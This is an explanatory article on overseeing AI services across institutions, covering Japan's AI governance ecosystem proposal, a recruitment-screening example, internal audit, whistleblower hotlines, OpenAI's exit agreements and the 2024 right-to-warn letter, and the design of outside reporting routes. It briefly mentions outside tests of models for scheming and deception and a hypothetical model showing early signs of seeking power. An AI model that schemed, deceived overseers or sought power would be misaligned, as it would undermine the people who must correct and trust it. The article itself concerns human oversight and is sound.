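# Overseeing AI Services Across Institutions: Auditors, Public Bodies and Whistleblowers

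## What a governance ecosystem for AI services is

A governance ecosystem for AI services is the set of separate institutions that together manage and check the risks of an AI service. It includes the companies that build and sell the service, their suppliers, auditors, insurers, standards bodies, government agencies, courts and the organisations that represent users. An AI service is a product or function that relies on an AI model, together with the organisation that runs it. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website and software that ranks job applicants. The organisation that offers the service is its provider, whether or not it built the underlying model.

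Companies in most industries manage the risks of their own products and answer for them to their own boards. This is harder for AI services, because the knowledge needed to judge a service is often spread across several companies. In July 2021, a study group of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body, proposed the "AI governance ecosystem" to address this problem.

### How an AI service is put together

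Many AI services pass through several firms before they reach the people they affect. A model developer trains a general-purpose model, partly on data from outside suppliers. A software vendor builds a product on that model, often with contractors and other firms' code libraries. A business customer buys the product and applies it to people who have no contract with the vendor, the developer or their suppliers.

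In recruitment screening, for example, a vendor sells employers software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The vendor rents the underlying model from a large AI company and adapts it with an employer's past applications and hiring decisions. The vendor is the provider, the employer is the customer, and the employer's recruiters are the users. The applicant may never learn that the vendor or the AI company had a part in the decision.

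*Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022), from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, presents a worked case of a simpler service of this kind, which a global firm called Company A builds for itself. The model sorts applications into pass and fail and highlights the keywords that most influenced the result. A recruiter then decides, with the approval of the head of personnel. Company A judges the model by its precision, with a target that 70% of the applicants it passes receive a job offer. The company does not measure how often the model rejects good applicants, because it lacks the data. Applicants who fail the screening usually never reach the interview that might have revealed the mistake. The model learns from the newest decisions each day, and the new version goes live automatically unless its score in testing falls below 70%.

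The case lists sixteen risks. Recruiters may rely too heavily on the model or feed wrong labels back into it. These two risks compound each other, because a recruiter who copies the model's verdicts trains the model on its own output. The results may be unfair to a particular group. An insider may query the model repeatedly to find the phrases that earn a pass, then leak them. Company A addresses these risks by dividing the work among its departments. The development team validates the training data, the IT department keeps usage logs, the personnel department watches for abuse, the legal department runs an internal reporting desk, and an internal audit department conducts audits.

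All of those departments answer to one top management, which approves the controls, but the companies involved in the bought-in service share no management. The AI company knows what went into the base model, the vendor holds the logs, and the employer knows whom it hired. If the service starts rejecting older applicants, the employer cannot tell from its own records whether the cause is the base model, the vendor's adaptation or its own past decisions. Each company may have a reporting desk, but the employer's desk has no authority over the vendor's engineers.

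### The study group's proposal

JDLA launched its study group, "AI governance and its Evaluation", in July 2020, chaired by Arisa Ema, an associate professor at the Institute for Future Initiatives and a member of JDLA's board. From the start, the group used "governance" to mean a system of management and evaluation by various actors. JDLA's *Study Group Outputs* summarises the July 2021 report, *AI Governance Ecosystem: Trusted AI with Industrial Structure*, in three recommendations: establish an AI governance ecosystem, take industrial structure into account when securing the reliability of AI, and publicise practical examples of Japan's particular problems. In the same month, an expert group of Japan's economy ministry (METI) published *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1*, which also took up the move from AI principles to governance.

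Ema explained the reasoning in a talk that September, recorded in JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #1* (2021). Large platform companies deal with consumers directly, but many Japanese companies sell to other businesses that then serve consumers, so the chain from developer to user can be long. It is debatable whether anyone can trace the cause of an accident back along such a chain, and developers and users may know nothing of concerns at the other end. Ema concluded that no single company can deal adequately with all the risks.

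Models that keep learning are also difficult to oversee because they no longer quite match the version that was tested. Company A's daily retraining is an example. In the group's discussion, one suggestion for self-driving cars was to stop the learning at a set point, so that the product has a fixed specification on delivery and leaves a log that users can understand. This helps less with a rented model, which the developer may replace.

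Ema's remaining reason is that the data used to train a model "can sometimes only be known internally". An outsider who tests the finished service may find no trace of problems such as falsified records. Ema therefore called for a system for whistleblowers against technical fraud. A whistleblower is an insider (an employee, a contractor or a supplier's worker) who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. This is the strongest of the three reasons for building oversight outside the company, because better testing does not remove it. Long chains and changing models make outside checks harder, but hidden data can make them fail entirely unless an insider reports it.

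The group mapped the bodies involved. The table follows the map's first version, JDLA's *Histories* (2021), but uses JDLA's task descriptions from a later edition.

| Part of the ecosystem | What it contains | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and rule formation | International cooperation, laws, ethics and contract guidelines, industry practice | Formulate principles and develop practices |
| Bodies for providers | Standards and certification, audit and assurance, third-party insurance, accident investigation | Give providers indicators and standards for their own governance |
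| Provider or developer | Management, organisational functions, the teams that build and run the service | Govern its own AI |
| Users | Business users, everyday users | Use the service |
| Data providers | Third parties that supply data | Provide data for development |
| Bodies for users | Media, education, first-party insurance, consumer protection | Protect users when problems or incidents occur |
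| Environment managers and third-party organisations | Open and government data, monitoring, security management, whistleblowing, third-party committees | Monitor data and algorithms, keep the environment secure, respond to incidents |

The applicant has an odd place in this scheme because the employer is the user. The bodies for users therefore serve the employer first, and Company A's chart labels the applicant a "data provider". The 2021 map also names no union, works council or applicants' association. In *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and Thalmann note that research especially lacks the perspective of workers' representatives on AI in personnel management.

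### Development, use and incidents

Ema proposed separate guidelines and ecosystems for each stage of a service's life, because the parties involved change. During development, a provider needs information from outside organisations and data from several sources. Lawmakers, standards bodies and industry groups supply the criteria. For the screening service, somebody has to decide what a fair result is before the vendor can design the service to produce one.

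Once the service is in use, organisations that support users should monitor it and assist them. Insurers can also play a part at this stage. JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #4* (2020) records that the study group heard from two of them. First-party insurance, such as fire cover, pays the policyholder, while third-party insurance pays people the policyholder has harmed. Tomoya Nagano of the insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido described a scheme in which a provider promises to refund part of its fee if the service misses a quality standard, and the insurer covers the provider's loss. Auditors and other third parties would help set the standard. The scheme was still under development. The session also showed that existing cyber insurance generally did not cover unfair discrimination caused by an AI system, a gap that matters for recruitment.

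Ema wanted whistleblowers to be able to work with third parties and insurers outside the organisation after an incident. JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #7* (2021) describes one such third party, the third-party committee, which is familiar from Japanese corporate scandals. When a whistleblower's report brings misconduct to light, the company sets up a team that includes lawyers and accountants. The team preserves documents and data, interviews the people involved, establishes the facts, analyses the causes and proposes ways to prevent a repeat. Companies usually follow the national bar federation's guidelines, but these have no legal force, so the committee's independence depends heavily on who appoints its members and what its contract allows them to do.

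The same session examined a railway accident in which public bodies played a larger part. On 1 June 2019 a driverless train on the Yokohama Seaside Line left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the stop at the end of the track. The Japan Transport Safety Board, a state body, investigated the cause. Within two weeks, a separate committee of experts, researchers and operators of driverless lines was formed. It confirmed the presumed cause, a broken wire, and established that other operators' trains would not move with the same fault. A railway research institute examined the proposed remedies, the operator installed them, and automated running resumed on 31 August. The train did not run on AI, but the study group had the same division of labour in mind, in which the operator does not have to diagnose the fault, judge the repair and warn the rest of the industry alone.

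The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, published a roadmap to a related idea, an "AI assurance ecosystem", modelled on industries where checking is well established, such as product safety and cyber security. The roadmap focuses on the market for checks and the services that supply them. JDLA's map also covers insurance, accident investigation and whistleblowing.

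### The three lines inside each company

A governance ecosystem supplements a company's own controls, for which the usual template is the three-lines model. The first line is the operating unit, which delivers the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line, typically risk management and compliance, supplies expertise and monitors and challenges the operating unit. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their work and reports to the board. The first two lines are part of management, but internal audit is independent so that the board has a source of information that management does not control.

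At the screening vendor, the product team would test the model for bias, a risk officer would question whether the test was good enough, and the internal auditors would check that the risk officer had done so and that somebody had acted on the answer.

The three lines of defense model spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed the model. The survey left out people who did not know the model, so the true share was probably lower. Big technology companies had internal audit functions in 2023 but did not seem to have adopted the model as a whole.

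Despite the model's popularity, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the sample was small and the survey recorded only perceptions. Critics also argue that staff in the operating unit often gain more from profit than from caution, that risk managers see only what the operating unit chooses to show them, and that nobody may really be in charge when several people share responsibility. Schuett accepts these shortcomings but thinks results depend mostly on how a company implements the model.

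One proposed fix for banks adds a fourth line of supervisory authorities and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. AI services need wider oversight because they involve more than one company. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023), a study from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, includes a chart that shows the three lines twice, once inside the provider and once inside the organisation that uses the service. The screening service probably needs a third set, at the developer of the base model. Each set reports to its own board, and none of the three boards oversees the whole service.

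### Audits, and what is not an audit

Internal and external audit differ in whom the auditor serves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. It is still internal audit if the company hires an outside firm to do some or all of the work, because the board remains the client. In an external audit, an independent third party examines the company or its service against stated criteria and states a conclusion that customers, regulators or the public can rely on. The internal auditor normally sees more, but the external auditor has less reason to please the company. That advantage shrinks when the company picks and pays the external auditor.

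An external audit is statutory if a law requires it, as with financial audits of listed companies, and voluntary if the company chooses to have one. A company that volunteers can usually also set the scope and timing and keep the result private. Japan had no law requiring AI audits when the University of Tokyo group wrote in 2023.

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. A useful evaluation of the screening service might compare its recommendations for pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. An auditor would also ask who chose the test, what result would have stopped the release, whether anyone overrode a bad result, and whether the version on sale is the one that passed. To answer these questions, the auditor would rely on records and interviews as much as on the model's output.

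Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, commission many evaluations. Gomez and colleagues list outside tests by METR for dangerous capabilities, by Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and by Irregular for skill at cyberattack. Developers also obtain security certificates. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was giving assurance (evidence-backed statements that controls work) about company-wide governance or about whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

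### Who pays, and who makes anyone join

The study group recognised that the main weakness of its proposal was that taking part costs money. According to JDLA's record of the September 2021 session, incentives are necessary to offset that cost. Ema's example was a certification scheme that would give end users some assurance about a company's AI governance. No single organisation could build one, so domestic and international organisations would have to work together with certification bodies. Participants found it hard to see who should be responsible for creating the incentives where businesses sell through other businesses. They also insisted that the ecosystem must not push responsibility onto third parties.

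In a second phase, the group applied the idea to personnel services. JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #8* (2022) says that by the end of this phase in June 2022, members had "a rough idea of the necessary rules, systems and structures" and wanted more research into specific areas. They noted that no guideline for auditing AI systems existed yet, and that even internal auditors were unsure how far they could go into ethically sensitive matters. More recent Japanese guidance has paid close attention to individual organisations. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) sets out seven phases for building AI governance within an organisation. It is written for organisations that plan to report under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme begun by the G7.

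Job applicants would benefit most from an audit that followed the screening service from base model to hiring decision, but they have no contract that lets them ask for one. The vendor could pay for the audit, but a rival that skipped it could charge less. The employer could require an audit before buying, though a small employer has little leverage over the vendor and almost none over the AI company that trained the base model. That company would have to open its training records to auditors for the sake of one customer among thousands.

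## Why one company's governance is not enough

Checking several companies costs money, and those companies already hold most of the knowledge that a check requires. Perhaps each company could oversee its own part of the service and rely on its staff to report problems internally. An internal channel is a reporting route that begins and ends inside the company, whether the report goes to a manager, a compliance officer, a hotline or the board. It is the best route for many problems.

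### The case for handling problems inside

The people who can judge a fault in an AI service are usually the people who built it. If an engineer at Company A, which built its own screening model, notices that recruiters are copying the model's verdicts, a colleague on the development team will understand the problem within minutes. A regulator would need the training data, the usage logs and somebody to explain both. The colleague can also act at once. If a warning takes a month to reach somebody with authority, a model that retrains daily will have gone through about thirty versions by then.

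Secrecy is also sometimes legitimate. A report about a hiring model may contain applicants' personal data, and a report about an unpatched security hole helps attackers. At a frontier developer, the finding itself may be dangerous, such as when a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that a trusted recipient inside the company has an advantage here because the information can stay within the organisation.

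Companies also have selfish reasons to listen. Schuett gives the example of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which lost 9% of its market value, or about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* lists reduced fraud, a better brand image and higher overall performance as benefits of internal reporting for firms.

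Strong incentives to report outside the company could even do harm. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes an economic model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker, who might fix it or report it outside for a reward. In the model, moderate rewards work as intended, but very large ones can backfire because they also affect what the manager is willing to share, and serious problems may then go unresolved. The model is theoretical, and it bears more on the size of rewards than on whether staff should have someone outside the company to turn to.

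### What the hotline records show

The best evidence for the company-led view comes from the records of NAVEX Global, a firm that sells whistleblower hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They looked at how many reports employees made, how much information each contained and how often managers reviewed them. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer and cheaper material lawsuits.

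*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from a working version of the two researchers' paper. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than most. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

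Stubben and Welch (2018) found that companies with many hotline reports did not face more lawsuits, which suggests that the number of reports does not simply track the number of problems. Heavier hotline use was not associated with more reports to regulators either. They conclude that all large companies have problems and that reports let managers deal with them before they grow. Many executives take the opposite view. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many leadership teams had set a goal of zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

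The study shows only an association. A company with patient, competent managers may both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits, in which case the hotline would explain little of the difference. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in the result. The reports covered matters such as harassment, workplace safety, theft and accounting, and it is unclear how far the result applies to disputes about whether a model is safe to release.

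Fines, lawsuits and settlements are also costs to the company. If a screening model wrongly rejects an applicant who never learns that a model was involved, the applicant is unlikely to sue. A hotline could therefore save a company a lot of money while doing little for the people outside it.

Stubben and Welch also found that some kinds of company use their hotlines less, including fast-growing companies, companies whose rules protect management from shareholders, and companies that show signs of misstated earnings. Internal channels therefore seem to be used less at some of the companies where outsiders would most want to hear from staff, and successful AI developers tend to grow fast.

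Even a report that reaches the right people may achieve nothing. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019) describes how whistleblowers at MiMedx Group told corporate officials in November 2016 about "channel stuffing", the practice of inflating sales by pushing surplus goods onto distributors. The company denied the allegation and sued two employees. The whistleblowers then sued the company over retaliation, which is any harm someone suffers for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or a legal threat. A long internal investigation later confirmed the misconduct, and MiMedx had to correct its accounts.

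### When the recipient works for the accused

At MiMedx, the report questioning the company's sales figures went to people who worked for the company. AI developers have the same problem. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer can appeal to more senior managers, but they all have a stake in the release too.

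The board of directors is meant to address this, but its non-executive members work part-time and depend on executives for most of what they know. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and lied to them, though Schuett warns that many details were not public. Most of the staff threatened to quit unless Altman returned. He returned within days, and most of the old board left. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) points out that employees held equity that would be worth millions of dollars if the company did well commercially. An employee who takes a safety concern to the board may therefore be acting against the financial interest of nearly every colleague.

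*OpenAI #8*, by Zvi, summarises the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable future systems. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about what he considered terrible cybersecurity and got no response. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the company admonished him for it. OpenAI later fired him for leaking information, although he says the document in question contained only information that was already public. Zvi stresses that this is one side of the story and that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. Outsiders had little means of deciding who was right, because the company that received the complaint also investigated the employee and decided to dismiss him.

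### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employer can also influence people after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms that OpenAI had been putting to departing employees. According to the online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it. If they refused, OpenAI threatened to take back their vested equity or make it unsellable. This equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned, often made up a large part of total pay. Employees who signed became personally liable, without limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's finding that even acknowledging the agreement breached it.

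Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign because he wanted to be able to criticise the company in the future. Time put the equity at stake at about $2 million. In an online discussion that simeon_c started about compensating him, Kokotajlo estimated that it was 85% or more of his family's net worth. He was still not completely free to speak, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied.

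Altman apologised after the Vox report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Within days, Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he had known, since he and other senior executives had reportedly signed papers containing the threat. The following year Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about his knowledge of company practices and his part in them. The declaration, which is one witness's allegation, accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

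On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to its former employees. According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), the company said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. It also said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing bans unless the promise was mutual. That exception may explain why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to "a majority of past employees" rather than all of them.

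If Altman's statement is correct, OpenAI never carried out the threat. It did not need to, because people deciding whether to sign had only the written terms to go by. The terms also applied to former employees, who no longer have a manager or internal channel that could help them and who may, for some years, know more about the company's models than anyone else not on its payroll. The company kept many of them quiet through a document that few outsiders knew about, and withdrew it only after journalists published its contents.

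### Dangers that break no law

Twelve days after OpenAI's message, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). The letter argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names.

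They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. The same difficulty arises inside a company, because a compliance officer compares conduct with a rule. If an accountant reports false invoices, a rule applies, and the officer knows what to do once the facts are clear. An engineer who believes that a week of testing was too short for a powerful new model may have no rule to point to. The complaint then looks like a disagreement between colleagues, which the manager responsible for the launch date usually wins.

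The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold vested economic benefits to punish such criticism. They would set up a verifiably anonymous process for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support a culture of open criticism, provided that staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should raise concerns through it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

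OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also created a hotline for anonymous concerns. Anonymity makes it harder to punish whoever raises a concern, but the signatories had asked for a process that would also send concerns to regulators and an independent organisation, so that someone outside the company would know what was reported.

Platformer was sympathetic to the request but found few specifics behind it. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in that day's press coverage was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's criticism is fair, although it also suggested that the signatories may have given few details because their agreements with their employers forbade them to say more.

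### Faults at another company, and silence

In the Bing complaint, people at OpenAI worried about a product that Microsoft operated using a model OpenAI had built. They could have reported their concerns through OpenAI's own channel, but the recipients could not have ordered Microsoft to withdraw the product. The recipients could only have raised the matter with Microsoft as a business partner, which would have strained the relationship somewhat.

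The same problem arises at more points when an employer buys recruitment software from a vendor. Suppose the vendor uses a contractor to label old job applications, and the contractor's workers fill in labels at random to meet their quota. A worker who objects can tell the contractor, but the contractor profits from the speed. The vendor's hotline may take calls only from its own employees, and the employer has probably never heard of the contractor. Even if all three companies had excellent internal reporting channels, the bad labels would still reach the model.

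Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these channels works. A year without reports may mean that nothing went wrong, that staff were afraid, or that nobody knew where to call. Secret promises not to criticise the company weaken the evidence further. An investor or a regulator would normally find it somewhat reassuring that former employees say nothing bad about a company, but not if most of them may have signed away the right to speak.

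In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine AI systems that a developer uses only within its own organisation, for example to write code or speed up AI research. They expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first, and some perhaps never to be released. They quote an international expert report: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." Products on public sale have users who notice faults and complain, but the developer's employees may be the only people in a position to see that something is wrong with an internal system.

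### Internal audit and ethics boards

Companies can repair some of these weaknesses on their own. Schuett proposed that frontier developers set up an internal audit unit. As far as he could tell from public information, none of them had one when he wrote. The chief risk officer would tell the directors how large the risks were, and the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that estimate. The auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company was keeping the promises in its safety framework. They could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers and take a case straight to the board, though Schuett concedes that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

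Senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors who are formally independent. In 2023, few candidates seemed to understand both auditing and AI. Some staff would resent the work as bureaucracy, and it would slow decisions down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months. He considers the delay worthwhile, but executives in a race with competitors may not. He also thinks outside auditors and regulation are still needed, because developers should not "grade their own homework".

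An ethics board is a group that a company appoints to promote ethical conduct. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that it could also receive reports from whistleblowers. It could pass a case to the directors and advise the whistleblower on legal help, or even on going to the press or a government agency. An ethics board can be a separate legal entity working under a contract, which makes it more independent of management than an internal audit unit. But its members usually work part-time and in most cases cannot force the directors to act. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier consider receiving whistleblower reports a promising role for the board, but warn that it could easily make things worse.

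Companies' attempts to set up outside oversight of themselves had a discouraging record up to 2023. Google closed its external advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the members. In June 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the ethics board it had had for about three years. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, which made their objection public but left Axon free to appoint a new body, as it did later that year. Meta's Oversight Board has more power, since its decisions on Facebook and Instagram content are binding. This shows that a company can limit its own power if it chooses to, at least over individual pieces of content.

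The table compares what a well-run version of each body could do about the weaknesses of an internal channel.

| Weakness | Internal audit unit | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient answers to the people complained about | Bypasses management, as long as managers do not gain influence over it | Bypasses management, but depends on directors who are willing to act |
| Pay and equity depend on the company | Can warn the board about threats, but has no money of its own to offer | Can suggest legal help |
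| Confidentiality terms bind the reporter | Gives the reporter somebody to talk to inside the company | Does the same, if its contract gives it access to confidential matters |
| The danger breaks no law | Can hold the company to its own written commitments | Can apply ethical principles where no rule exists |
| The fault lies with a supplier | Can look only as far as the supply contract allows | Can advise the company to change supplier |
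| Outsiders cannot interpret silence | Normally reports in private | Can speak publicly if its terms permit, or resign |

Both bodies are most useful when the directors want to know the truth and management obstructs them. If the directors themselves prefer not to know, neither body can do much, and whoever raised the concern must either give up or take it outside the company.

### Thirty people who reported

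In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at how people in other industries have made that choice. They randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Almost three-quarters took place in the United States. The researchers spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic sources to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and the course of events.

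Many of the results are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear. The lower figure counts each unclear case as a no, and the upper figure counts it as a yes. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57%. It helped the careers of 17–30%, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement of a pollution case and became a well-known campaigner.

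At least 90% of the 30 were insiders, and most of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also bore a grudge. The obstacles they overcame resemble the weaknesses of internal channels. At least 43% feared retaliation, at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on the report, and at least 47% faced social pressure.

Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside the organisation, and by the last report at least 83% had gone outside. Beri and Baker treat whistleblowing as a drawn-out process in which people report to one recipient after another, each more independent than the one before.

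The sample is biased because people on a list of notable whistleblowers are there because they became famous, usually because their report had an effect. When a manager promptly fixes a reported fault, no journalist writes about it. The study therefore cannot show how often internal reports succeed, and it probably understates how many people first report internally. The retaliation figure could be too high, because dismissals make better news stories, or too low, because the sample omits people whom threats silenced before anyone listened. With 30 cases, a change in three of them moves any percentage by ten points.

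Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and consider the finding on anonymity the least reliable. Only four of the 30 tried to stay anonymous, as one would expect in a list of famous people. Beri and Baker are more confident about the movement from internal to external reporting, because Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same pattern in an earlier study that did not depend on famous cases.

The 30 cases are consistent with the hotline records. Stubben and Welch counted close to two million reports, the great majority of which must have been routine matters too minor for news coverage. Beri and Baker studied a few disputes that became public, many after an internal report had failed. A company can therefore have a busy, useful hotline and still be unable to handle a serious complaint about its own leadership.

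Such disputes can last a long time. In the 19 cases of continuous wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years.

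## Designing a reporting route that leads outside the company

An insider who gives up on the company's own channel usually has to work out alone whom to contact, what evidence to bring and what the law allows. A planned route settles those questions in advance. It leads to at least one outside recipient, a body that may lawfully receive an insider's report. A legislature or an industry association can create such a route, and a large customer can require one in a purchase contract.

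*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower protection among the key ways to make AI developers more transparent. Staff at ordinary AI services need this protection too. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal) describes a complaint that a Facebook tool let employers show job advertisements only to men. People who could complain were hard to find, because users do not know which advertisements they are not seeing. Staff who build or run such a tool are much better placed to notice who is being excluded.

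### Who may report

The simplest rule is that only employees can use the route. The recipient can check who they are, and the company can discipline anyone who lies. In the recruitment example, however, the first person to see that the training labels are random works for a labelling contractor, and the first to notice strange rejections may be a recruiter at the employer. A route open only to the vendor's employees would exclude both.

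Allowing more kinds of people to report brings in some who have only partial information, including some with a grudge, so someone has to sort their reports. The sorting seems worthwhile because the recipient can judge a report by its contents. For example, a former contractor's dated copy of the test results is better evidence than a rumour from a current employee.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, agents, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. But OpenAI tells outside workers to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. If the screening vendor had the same rule, the labeller would have to complain first to the firm that profits from the random labels.

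### What they may report

Reports of lawbreaking are the easiest to handle, but a route limited to them would leave out the dangers that worried the signatories of the 2024 open letter, because no law covered those dangers yet.

Letting staff report breaches of the company's own safety policy closes part of that gap without new legislation. An engineer can then point out that a promised test never took place. But the company writes the policy and can change it, and nobody can report it for breaking a promise it has deleted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger limit.

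Serious danger is the broadest ground for reporting. Companies object, with some justification, that it turns every lost argument about a launch date into a whistleblowing case. A designer can narrow it by asking for a reasonable belief in a specific danger, with some account of who could suffer and how. For the screening service, the definition should include harm to many people at once, such as the rejection of thousands of older applicants, which a definition limited to catastrophes would exclude.

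### Who receives the report

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, so it suits cases where a company has broken a rule and is hiding the evidence. But it may lack staff who understand the model, and it can act only within its legal remit. The insider may have to become a witness, and a careless regulator can reveal the insider's identity.

A neutral body collects reports, removes the names and warns whoever can fix the problem. It cannot punish anyone, so people are more willing to tell it about their own mistakes, but companies can also ignore its warnings.

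An independent adviser helps insiders decide whether they have a case. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit project that supports insiders at frontier developers. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) mentions an advisory service called Third Opinion. The insider asks a question anonymously on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information, and independent experts answer it. An engineer could ask whether a week of testing is unusually short for a model with certain abilities, without naming the model. The adviser has no power over the company, and talking to one may not legally count as a protected report.

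| | Regulator | Neutral collector | Independent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the insider provides | Evidence, and often a name | An account of what happened | A question without company secrets |
| Power over the company | Orders and penalties | None, but can warn many firms at once | None |
| Example in the screening service | The vendor conceals a test that found unlawful bias | Recruiters at several employers notice the same odd rejections | An engineer doubts that the bias test was good enough |

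These recipients can work in sequence. An adviser can tell an engineer that the concern is justified and that a regulator has the power to investigate it. A collector that receives the same complaint from staff at four employers can tell the regulator that the fault probably lies in the shared base model.

### How a neutral collector works in aviation

The best-known neutral collector of safety reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it as an independent third party. Pilots can therefore describe a mistake without confessing it to the agency that can suspend them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* also lists air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and drone crews as users. They may report hazards as well as incidents.

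A report goes first to an analyst who knows the work. NASA employs active and retired pilots, as well as retired controllers and mechanics, as analysts. The analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter and keeps the details that matter for safety. If the report points to a hazard that needs correcting, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to act. The anonymised report can also go into a database that researchers search for patterns. According to its *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports. It leaves that to the authorities that can investigate.

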